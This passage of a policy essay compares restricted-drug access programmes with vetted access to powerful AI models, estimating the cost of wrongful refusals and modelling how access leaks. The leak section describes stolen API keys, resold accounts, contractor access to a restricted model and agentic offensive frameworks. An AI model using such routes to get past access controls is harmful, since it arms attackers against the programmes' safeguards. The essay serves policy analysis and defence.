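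Help for doctors worked better. From 2017, a University of Michigan programme offered clinicians free consultations and training, with counties across the state joining at different times. The numbers of prescribers and patients rose soon after a county joined, but not in counties still waiting to join. The study ended in 2020, when the waiver was still in force, so the support worked despite the paperwork.

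### Changing a restriction instead of ending it

FDA loosened its restrictions on mifepristone, a drug used for abortion, without removing them all. Patients once had to collect the drug in person from a certified provider. FDA lifted that rule temporarily during the Covid-19 pandemic, then made the change permanent in January 2023 and required pharmacies that dispense the drug to be certified. Prescribers still had to be certified, but patients could now see one remotely and receive the tablets by post.

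FDA still checks who supplies mifepristone but no longer makes patients travel to get it. Stanford Law School suggests the same approach for other restricted drugs. It would help a patient who lives far from a certified doctor, but not one who needs Lemtrada, because that patient has to be in a clinic when a reaction to the infusion begins. Opponents of abortion have fought the mifepristone change, but it is still a useful example of dropping one part of a restriction while keeping another.

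### The case for keeping the programmes

A restricted drug may be hard to get, but without the restriction it might not be on sale at all. *Don't sell out safety* (Worthy, 2016), written for the Aimed Alliance, a health policy group, makes this argument using vigabatrin, which FDA could approve for patients with severe epilepsy only because the programme reduced the danger to their sight. Since FDA reserves its strictest requirements for drugs it would otherwise refuse, a riociguat patient's month-long wait should be compared with never getting the drug, not with an ordinary prescription.

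Worthy adds that in 2011 FDA had begun releasing 145 of its first 222 programmes from their requirements, which suggests it was willing to drop requirements it no longer needed. Worthy was also opposing the kind of legislation that Congress later passed as the CREATES Act.

The argument for restricting a drug is strongest on the day FDA approves it. It weakens as doctors learn about the danger, and someone has to notice when it no longer holds, which took decades for clozapine. A programme can also suppress treatment that later proves worthwhile. Doctors prescribed eltrombopag, a drug for a blood disorder, less often for a then-unapproved use while it had a restricted programme, and FDA later approved that use.

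### Five predictions for AI

The drug evidence yields five predictions about AI access programmes. Each comes with an observation that would prove it wrong.

| What happened with drugs | Prediction for AI | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who rarely see a disease send patients elsewhere instead of enrolling | Small organisations will abandon applications more often than large ones | Both complete the applications they start at the same rate |
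| Certified centres are sparse in some regions | Approved users will be concentrated in rich countries and established institutions, even more than the relevant work is | Approved users match the spread of people who report software flaws or publish in the field |
| FDA suspended parts of the clozapine programme years before removing it | Developers will adjust classifiers within months but keep application rules for at least six months after an open-weight model matches the restricted ability | A developer drops the application for that ability within six months |
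| Buprenorphine prescribers increased by 27% and patients by about 2% | When a developer drops an application, eligible users will increase much faster than active ones | Active use grows as fast as eligibility, without extra help |
| The iPLEDGE changeover delayed patients who had already qualified | New login or identity rules will interrupt approved users who did nothing wrong | The share of approved users active each month does not fall in the next two months |

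The fifth prediction can be tested once Anthropic's new login rules for Defense Access take effect on 15 December 2026. Security teams that run scans through API keys will have to rebuild those scans. Anthropic can count how many of the members active in November are still active in February. OpenAI's mistaken removal of some Daybreak Blue members fits the prediction, but one technical fault is weak evidence.

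Anthropic's quick rewrite of its biology classifier fits the third prediction, but the company's application rules are harder to judge. GLM-5.3, which nearly matches Claude Mythos Preview at writing exploits, came out in late August, so the six months end in late February 2027. The prediction will have held if Anthropic still requires an application then for abilities no greater than Mythos Preview's. Anthropic could reasonably keep requiring one for stronger models.

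### What AI programmes reveal so far

Little public evidence exists on how many people AI access programmes turn away. Anthropic publishes target times for its two lower cybersecurity tiers, but not how long applicants actually wait. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a refusal rate, the number of people who abandon an application, or a breakdown of either by organisation size or country.

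The published requirements suggest who will struggle to qualify. For example, two excellent testers who started a firm last spring would fail Anthropic's one-year rule unless they had an accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. The Brazilian complaint about blocked biomedical questions fits the second prediction, but it is a single case. A developer could easily settle the question by publishing its approvals and refusals by country.

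Lavinda surveyed ten academic programmes in September 2026, expecting to find hidden conditions that researchers could not meet without their institution's help, but found only three across all ten. Five programmes openly limited eligibility to certain kinds of institution. The larger problem was that, after the award, the public rules in eight or nine of the ten, depending on the coding, did not establish that a researcher could use the access without further approval from the institution. Lavinda calls the difference between receiving access and being allowed to use it the "authorization gap". AI models coded the terms in two separate passes, which agreed well on simple facts, such as eligibility by institution, but less well on whether the rules allowed use without further approval.

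Lavinda, a researcher, won a 25-seat team workspace from one of the programmes and asked the university's IT department whether supervised students could use it with public scientific data. University policy required staff to ask before acquiring even a free AI tool. The department's system issued a ticket, but nobody had replied eighteen days later or by the time the paper appeared. One case cannot show how common such delays are, and Lavinda had a personal interest in the outcome. Still, the case resembles what happened to clozapine patients when a pharmacy chain kept its old procedures. In both cases, the organisation that ran the restriction had approved access, but another organisation held it up.

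A developer can find out that a university's IT department is a problem, even if it cannot fix the department. Lavinda recommends that programmes record how many awards lead to real use, how long the first use takes, whether the institution has cleared the work, and whether the work continues after a fixed period such as 90 days. The first two figures would also test the prediction about eligible and active users.

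Renewing access takes further work. Lavinda's data list a one-year term for Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, and about six months for high-risk work. A laboratory that spends two months getting its university's approval would have only four months of high-risk access left. A short term limits how long researchers can keep access after changing jobs, but it also means that any administrative delay uses up a larger share of the access period.

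### How many honest people for each misuser?

Suppose that 100,000 people apply for a restricted model, and 10 of them intend to misuse it. The developer's check stops 9 of the 10 and wrongly refuses 5% of everyone else. The numbers are invented, but as with the requests that classifiers flag, most of the people the check stops are honest:

- Legitimate applicants refused: 5% of 99,990, or about 5,000
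- Misusers refused: 9
- Legitimate applicants refused for each misuser stopped: about 5,000 ÷ 9, or some 555

About 0.2% of refused applicants would be misusers. A refusal is therefore very poor evidence that someone is dangerous, and a developer that shared its list of refusals with other companies would mostly be spreading its own mistakes.

Restricting access is worthwhile if stopping one misuser prevents more harm than refusing 555 honest people causes. If each wrongful refusal costs the applicant $2,000 in lost time and delayed work, stopping one misuser costs about $1.1 million. That would be justified if the misuser would otherwise have caused $20 million of damage, but not if they would only have sent slightly better phishing emails.

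The developer also has to ask whether the refusal prevents the harm. Many misusers would fail anyway, and some would use another model instead. If only one refusal in ten prevents an attack, the attack has to cause more than $11 million in damage to justify the check. If anyone can download an equivalent model, the refusal may prevent nothing, and the check burdens 5,000 people for no benefit. The check is much easier to justify for help with a biological weapon, because a one in 1,000 chance of preventing a $10 billion disaster is worth $10 million, well above the $1.1 million cost.

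Refusing some honest applicants also does much more harm than refusing others. A refused hobbyist may lose a weekend project, but a refused engineer at a company that supplies software to hospitals may leave a flaw unfixed in hundreds of them, which could cost more than the attack that the check prevented. A developer that assumes the same $2,000 loss for every honest applicant it refuses will therefore understate the cost of refusing defenders.

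The 5,000 refusals probably won't be spread evenly across applicants. Suppose the developer wrongly refuses 2% of the 80,000 applicants from large institutions and 17% of the other 20,000. The total is still 5,000, but 3,400 of those people come from the smaller group. A published average of 5% would not show this difference.

The sum leaves out people who give up before applying. If 10,000 legitimate users give up at the form, a total of 15,000 go without access, or about 1,670 for each misuser stopped. Some misusers will also give up, which is a point in the check's favour, but nobody can count either group.

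A developer can improve these figures more easily by refusing fewer legitimate applicants than by catching the last misuser. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% reduces the number of legitimate applicants refused to about 111 for each misuser stopped. Catching all 10 misusers at the old error rate reduces it only to about 500. A quick second review would lower the error rate, provided the reviewer sees new evidence, but a reviewer who simply gives everyone the benefit of the doubt will let in the misusers too.

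The pregnancy test in iPLEDGE is a less burdensome check because it is rarely wrong and a patient can repeat it within days. A rejected applicant to Anthropic's cybersecurity programme can also try again after seven days, but that helps only if the applicant can obtain a better document, and a new firm that has to show it is a year old may need to wait much longer.

The share of misusers among applicants matters most. Suppose the developer applies the strict check only to a small tier for writing exploits, which draws 1,000 applicants, including the same 10 misusers. At the same error rates, the check wrongly refuses about 50 people, or between five and six for each misuser stopped. That is about a hundredth of the ratio when the check covers the whole programme. This favours light checks for ordinary defensive work, where there are many applicants and most are harmless, and strict ones for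 the few abilities that attackers particularly want.

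## How access leaks

A restriction can fail by keeping out honest people or by letting in people it was meant to exclude. Drug specialists call the second failure diversion. Medicines leave the approved route in four main ways: a patient with a real need passes tablets on, a patient deceives a prescriber, a prescriber sells prescriptions, or somebody steals stock. AI access can leak in much the same ways, but the amounts that escape are very different because a login, unlike a tablet, can be used repeatedly.

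### Where misused medicines come from

The US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) runs a yearly national survey of people aged 12 and over, and asks those who misused a prescription drug in the past year where they got it the last time. Misuse means taking a drug in any way a doctor did not direct, so it includes a patient who takes a double dose from their own bottle. The table gives the answers for 2024. The pain relievers in it are mostly opioids.

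| Source of the most recent drug misused | Pain relievers | Stimulants |
|---|---|---|
| Friend or relative, free | 31.3% | 52.6% |
| Friend or relative, bought | 6.9% | 13.2% |
| Friend or relative, taken without asking | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| Prescription from one doctor | 40.5% | 21.7% |
| Prescriptions from several doctors | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Stolen from a doctor's office, clinic, hospital or pharmacy | 1.3% | 0.1% |
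| Dealer or other stranger | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| Some other way | 6.4% | 3.1% |

Few people steal from a pharmacy or buy from a dealer. The survey also asks where the friend or relative got the drug, and in nearly nine cases out of ten it was a prescription from one doctor. The number of answers suggests that this question went to people who had received the drug free. If so, one doctor's prescription was the origin of about two-thirds of the most recent misuse, either directly or through one gift:

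- Pain relievers: 40.5% + (86.7% of 31.3%) ≈ 68%
- Stimulants: 21.7% + (87.1% of 52.6%) ≈ 68%

Most of these supplies would look legitimate in a pharmacy's records, because a doctor prescribed the tablets, a pharmacist dispensed them, and they were passed on only later, at home.

The survey cannot distinguish a patient who lied to get the drug from one who had real pain and later took too much. It also counts people, not tablets, so thousands of patients at a corrupt clinic would each be recorded as getting the drug from one doctor. Getting prescriptions from several doctors, the pattern that state monitoring databases exist to catch, is rare. The databases may be part of the reason, but getting leftover tablets from a friend is also much easier than seeing several doctors.

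### A company that sold prescriptions

Done Global, a Californian telehealth company, sold monthly subscriptions to people seeking treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Its founder, Ruthia He, and its former clinical president, David Brody, were convicted in November 2025. In July 2026 the court sentenced He to six years in prison and Brody to two. According to the IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced to 72 months* (2026), they unlawfully distributed more than 37 million pills of Adderall, a stimulant, and defrauded insurers of more than $12 million.

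Done spent more than $40 million on social media advertisements that persuaded people they had ADHD. It capped first appointments at half the usual length and pressed clinicians to prescribe to patients they did not believe had the condition. It fired or refused to hire clinicians who would not do so, and paid others up to $60,000 a month.

Federal law does not allow refills of Adderall, so a prescriber is supposed to consider each new supply. Done's software generated a message that the patient wanted more, and a clinician signed a new prescription in about 30 seconds. Some patients went years without an appointment, and some prescriptions continued after the patient had died. Brody signed prescriptions for 394,324 pills, about 60 for each of 6,559 patients he had never examined.

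Done paid prescribers for signatures instead of paying a fee that didn't depend on prescribing, and their medical licences then offered little protection. Pharmacies were a better safeguard because they did not share Done's revenue and could see how many prescriptions came from one company. National chains began blocking Done's prescriptions. The IRS reports that Done's founder, Ruthia He, responded by creating a second company to get round the blocks.

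### Why some closed programmes hardly leak

A similar scheme for riociguat, the lung drug, is hard to imagine because a healthy person has no use for it. Natalizumab is an even clearer case, because staff give it by infusion in a certified centre, so the patient has no tablets to take home, and almost nobody without the disease would want any. Both the closed programme and the low demand limit diversion, so researchers cannot credit the programme with the whole result.

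Isotretinoin falls in between. Some people with acne would like to skip the pregnancy tests, and a friend may have spare capsules. But most of these people can get a prescription, and the drug does not produce a high.

Fast-acting fentanyl is a better test, since FDA required a restricted programme for a drug that outsiders badly wanted. Jobski, Bantel and Hoffmann (2022) point out in *Abuse, dependence and withdrawal associated with fentanyl* that the properties that make fentanyl a useful painkiller also make it attractive for abuse. Large numbers of patients who did not qualify got the drug through the programme, even though it required signed forms. Sodium oxybate, the narcolepsy drug, is chemically the same as the illegal drug GHB, and its programme is much tighter, requiring an adult to sign for every delivery. But people who want GHB can buy it from illegal makers without a diagnosis,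 so the programme has probably faced less pressure than the drug's reputation suggests.

Diversion may also fall when outsiders find a cheaper substitute. Pain News Network's *Illicit Use of Rx Opioids Down Significantly* reports a fall in the illicit use of prescription opioids, drawing on tests by the laboratory Millennium Health. It also quotes an observer who says methamphetamine and cocaine are plentiful and extremely inexpensive in many communities, and who thinks people who use drugs tend to move to whatever is cheap and potent. Tighter prescribing probably helped too, but cheap street drugs give people less reason to seek someone else's leftover tablets.

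### The same routes into AI models

For AI, the four drug routes correspond roughly to shared accounts, false applicants, misuse by a vetted organisation or its contractor, and stolen credentials. The table compares the evidence each leaves for an auditor.

| Route | Trace left by a drug | Trace left by an AI account |
|---|---|---|
| An approved user shares | The patient has fewer tablets, but nobody counts them | One account with two people's habits |
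| An applicant deceives | An ordinary prescription | An ordinary approval |
| A trusted insider misuses the position | Unusually many prescriptions from one source | Work that does not fit the organisation's business |
| Somebody steals | A shortage in the stock | A login that still works for its owner |

**Sharing.** Unlike someone who gives away tablets, a person who shares a login loses nothing. Many people who share will see no harm in it, like the friends who hand out stimulants. A penetration tester might lend an approved account to a colleague whose application is still pending. OpenAI's hardware keys make this less convenient because, as Biometric Update explains, the login credential is hard to copy between devices. The key, like a bottle of tablets, can therefore be in only one place at a time, but an approved user can still type in someone else's questions.

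**False applicants.** An applicant can get through vetting by lying about their purpose, as some patients did to get fentanyl. Ordinary accounts get much lighter checks, and deception there happens on a large scale. When Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude's abilities, it described commercial resellers who supply access to Claude in places where the company does not sell it. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

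**Insiders and contractors.** The best-known leak of a restricted model came through a supplier. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a small group from a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission since the day Anthropic announced it. One member had worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a third-party vendor's environment and had no evidence that the activity had gone further. The group told Bloomberg that it wanted to try new models and had not used this one for cyberattacks.

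Even if that is true, curious outsiders had reached a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public, without passing its vetting of partners. Chan and colleagues treat insiders as a distinct risk in biology because they too bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring. A developer that vets 200 partners also depends on everyone who handles the model on its behalf. Drug manufacturers are similarly exposed through warehouses and delivery firms, but one stolen box of capsules cannot supply the whole country.

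There seems to be no public case of a vetted organisation selling restricted AI access as a business, which would be the equivalent of Done Global. The incentive exists, because rejected firms would pay for the access a top-tier firm has. Anthropic forbids firms from selling a service built on its cyber programme without separate approval, which addresses this if someone checks what approved firms are selling.

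**Stolen credentials.** Businesses usually connect their software to a model through an API key, which works from anywhere. In January 2025 Microsoft disclosed a lawsuit against a group it accused of stealing these keys from paying customers and reselling access to OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud. Buyers used the models to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft later named four of the people it held responsible, who were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

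Criminals have since used stolen API keys for hacking. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the security company Bitsight's finding that stolen keys power an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums. The key's owner pays for the scans and may learn of the theft only from the bill.

### The British finding on resold access

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) connected resold access to a broader rise in attacks. According to its blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), organisations in several sectors had reported attacks since September that used "agentic offensive frameworks", software in which AI agents search for weaknesses and try to exploit them. Developers originally built these frameworks for authorised security testing. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking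 rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that private security companies are tracking the same rise.

The NCSC attributed the lower cost of AI-driven attacks largely to the wide availability of the frameworks used to run them, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The main framework at the time was Artex, which was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

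The statement is official evidence that resold access contributes to real attacks, but it does not separate attacks that used resold access from those that used open models. It is also weak evidence of leakage from vetted programmes, because ordinary model access may have been enough. The attackers exploited only known weaknesses, and the agency said the agents' tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. Martin adds that the frameworks are noisy and so easy to detect, though the agency expects that future ones may be stealthier.

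### How much escapes in one leak

Someone who diverts a packet of isotretinoin has 30 capsules, whether the theft comes to light the next day or never. Someone who takes over an AI account can keep using it until the provider or the owner notices. The expected number of unauthorised requests in a year is therefore the product of four numbers:

L = N × p × d × r

N is the number of verified accounts, p the share that somebody compromises in a year, d the average number of days before detection, and r the requests the intruder sends each day. Suppose a provider has 10,000 verified accounts, loses control of 0.1% of them a year, takes five days to notice and sees 1,000 unauthorised requests a day from each:

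10,000 × 0.001 × 5 × 1,000 = 50,000 requests

If ten compromised accounts each send 5,000 requests before the provider detects them, the total is 50,000. Halving either the compromise rate or the detection time cuts the total to 25,000, and halving both cuts it to 12,500. Lowering the daily cap on requests has the same proportional effect, but it also slows down honest users who run large scans.

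The two improvements burden different people. Halving the compromise rate might require the provider to issue hardware keys to all 10,000 users to prevent five incidents. Faster detection mostly adds work for the provider, but it also produces false alarms. A monitoring program that wrongly suspends 1% of accounts a week would interrupt honest users about 5,200 times a year to find ten intruders. Messaging account holders to ask whether they made the unusual requests would be less disruptive, as banks have found with card payments. This would work against thieves, but not against an owner who shared the account or is misusing it.

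The average also doesn't show how long individual leaks last. Suppose the provider finds nine of the ten intruders after one day and the last after 41. The average is still five days, but the last intruder makes 41,000 of the 50,000 requests. Requiring every user to log in again each week with a physical key would cut that intruder's requests to 7,000 and the total to 16,000, even if detection didn't improve. iPLEDGE limits isotretinoin patients to a month's supply for a similar reason. Done's automatic prescriptions were more like a leaked account, because pills kept coming until someone intervened.

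Halving detection time and halving the compromise rate are equally useful only if every unauthorised request does about the same harm. That may be roughly true of an intruder who scans thousands of websites, but other projects need a certain number of answers to succeed. If an attack takes 2,000 requests, all ten intruders in the original example finish it. They still finish if detection takes 2.5 days, because each can send 2,500 requests in that time. Halving the compromise rate stops five of them, but detection in less than two days stops all ten.

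In the extreme case, one answer could contain most of what an attacker needs. Fast detection then helps investigators but does little to limit the harm, so the provider has to rely on keeping intruders out and blocking the answer.

### What the drug record predicts

The survey suggests that approved people will cause most leaks from vetted AI programmes, through sharing, carelessness or misuse. Theft should still be far more common than in the survey, where it accounted for 1.3% of pain reliever cases and 0.1% of stimulant cases. A pharmacy thief has to be in the building, while a thief of API keys can copy them from another continent without removing the originals. OpenAI and Anthropic could test the prediction by publishing the cause of each compromise of a verified account. If theft caused most cases even after the companies required hardware keys, the drug comparison would be misleading.

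Leakage probably also varies with demand. Access for writing exploits is likely to leak as prescription stimulants do, since many professionals want it for legitimate work and criminals can make money with it. Anthropic's tier for testing power grids and flight systems has fewer potential buyers, although a hostile state might badly want access. Counting leaks would therefore make that tier look safer than it is.

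Wrongful refusals could also create demand for resold access. In the earlier illustration, a developer wrongly refused about 5,000 honest applicants while stopping nine misusers. If only one in 20 of those applicants bought access from a reseller, the reseller would have about 250 honest customers. Their money would keep the business going, and their harmless requests would help hide the misusers among its clients. The developer could reduce this demand by approving more honest applicants, which would cost much less than chasing resellers.

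Leaks are a worse problem for AI cyber tools than for drugs because demand is high and one leak provides an almost unlimited supply. A diverted Adderall pill can be used only once, but a reseller can supply the same AI account to several buyers at once, and a buyer can use the proceeds of one attack to pay for the next. The telehealth company Done needed clinicians to sign every prescription, which left a trail that prosecutors could follow, whereas an AI reseller needs no one's signature after the first login.

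Attackers have less reason to steal access to Claude Mythos Preview now that anyone can download an open-weight model that nearly matches it at writing exploits. Cheap street drugs may have reduced the use of diverted painkillers in the same way. If leaks from the cyber programmes fall next year, that will therefore be poor evidence that the developers' checks have improved.

Demand for restricted biological help is probably much lower than demand for restricted drugs, because few criminals can make money from it, so leaks should be rarer. But a single leak may be enough to cause serious harm, and the provider may detect it too late, so the number of people with access matters most. At the same rate of 0.1% a year, a tier with 10,000 accounts would leak ten a year on average, while a tier with 200 would leak one every five years.
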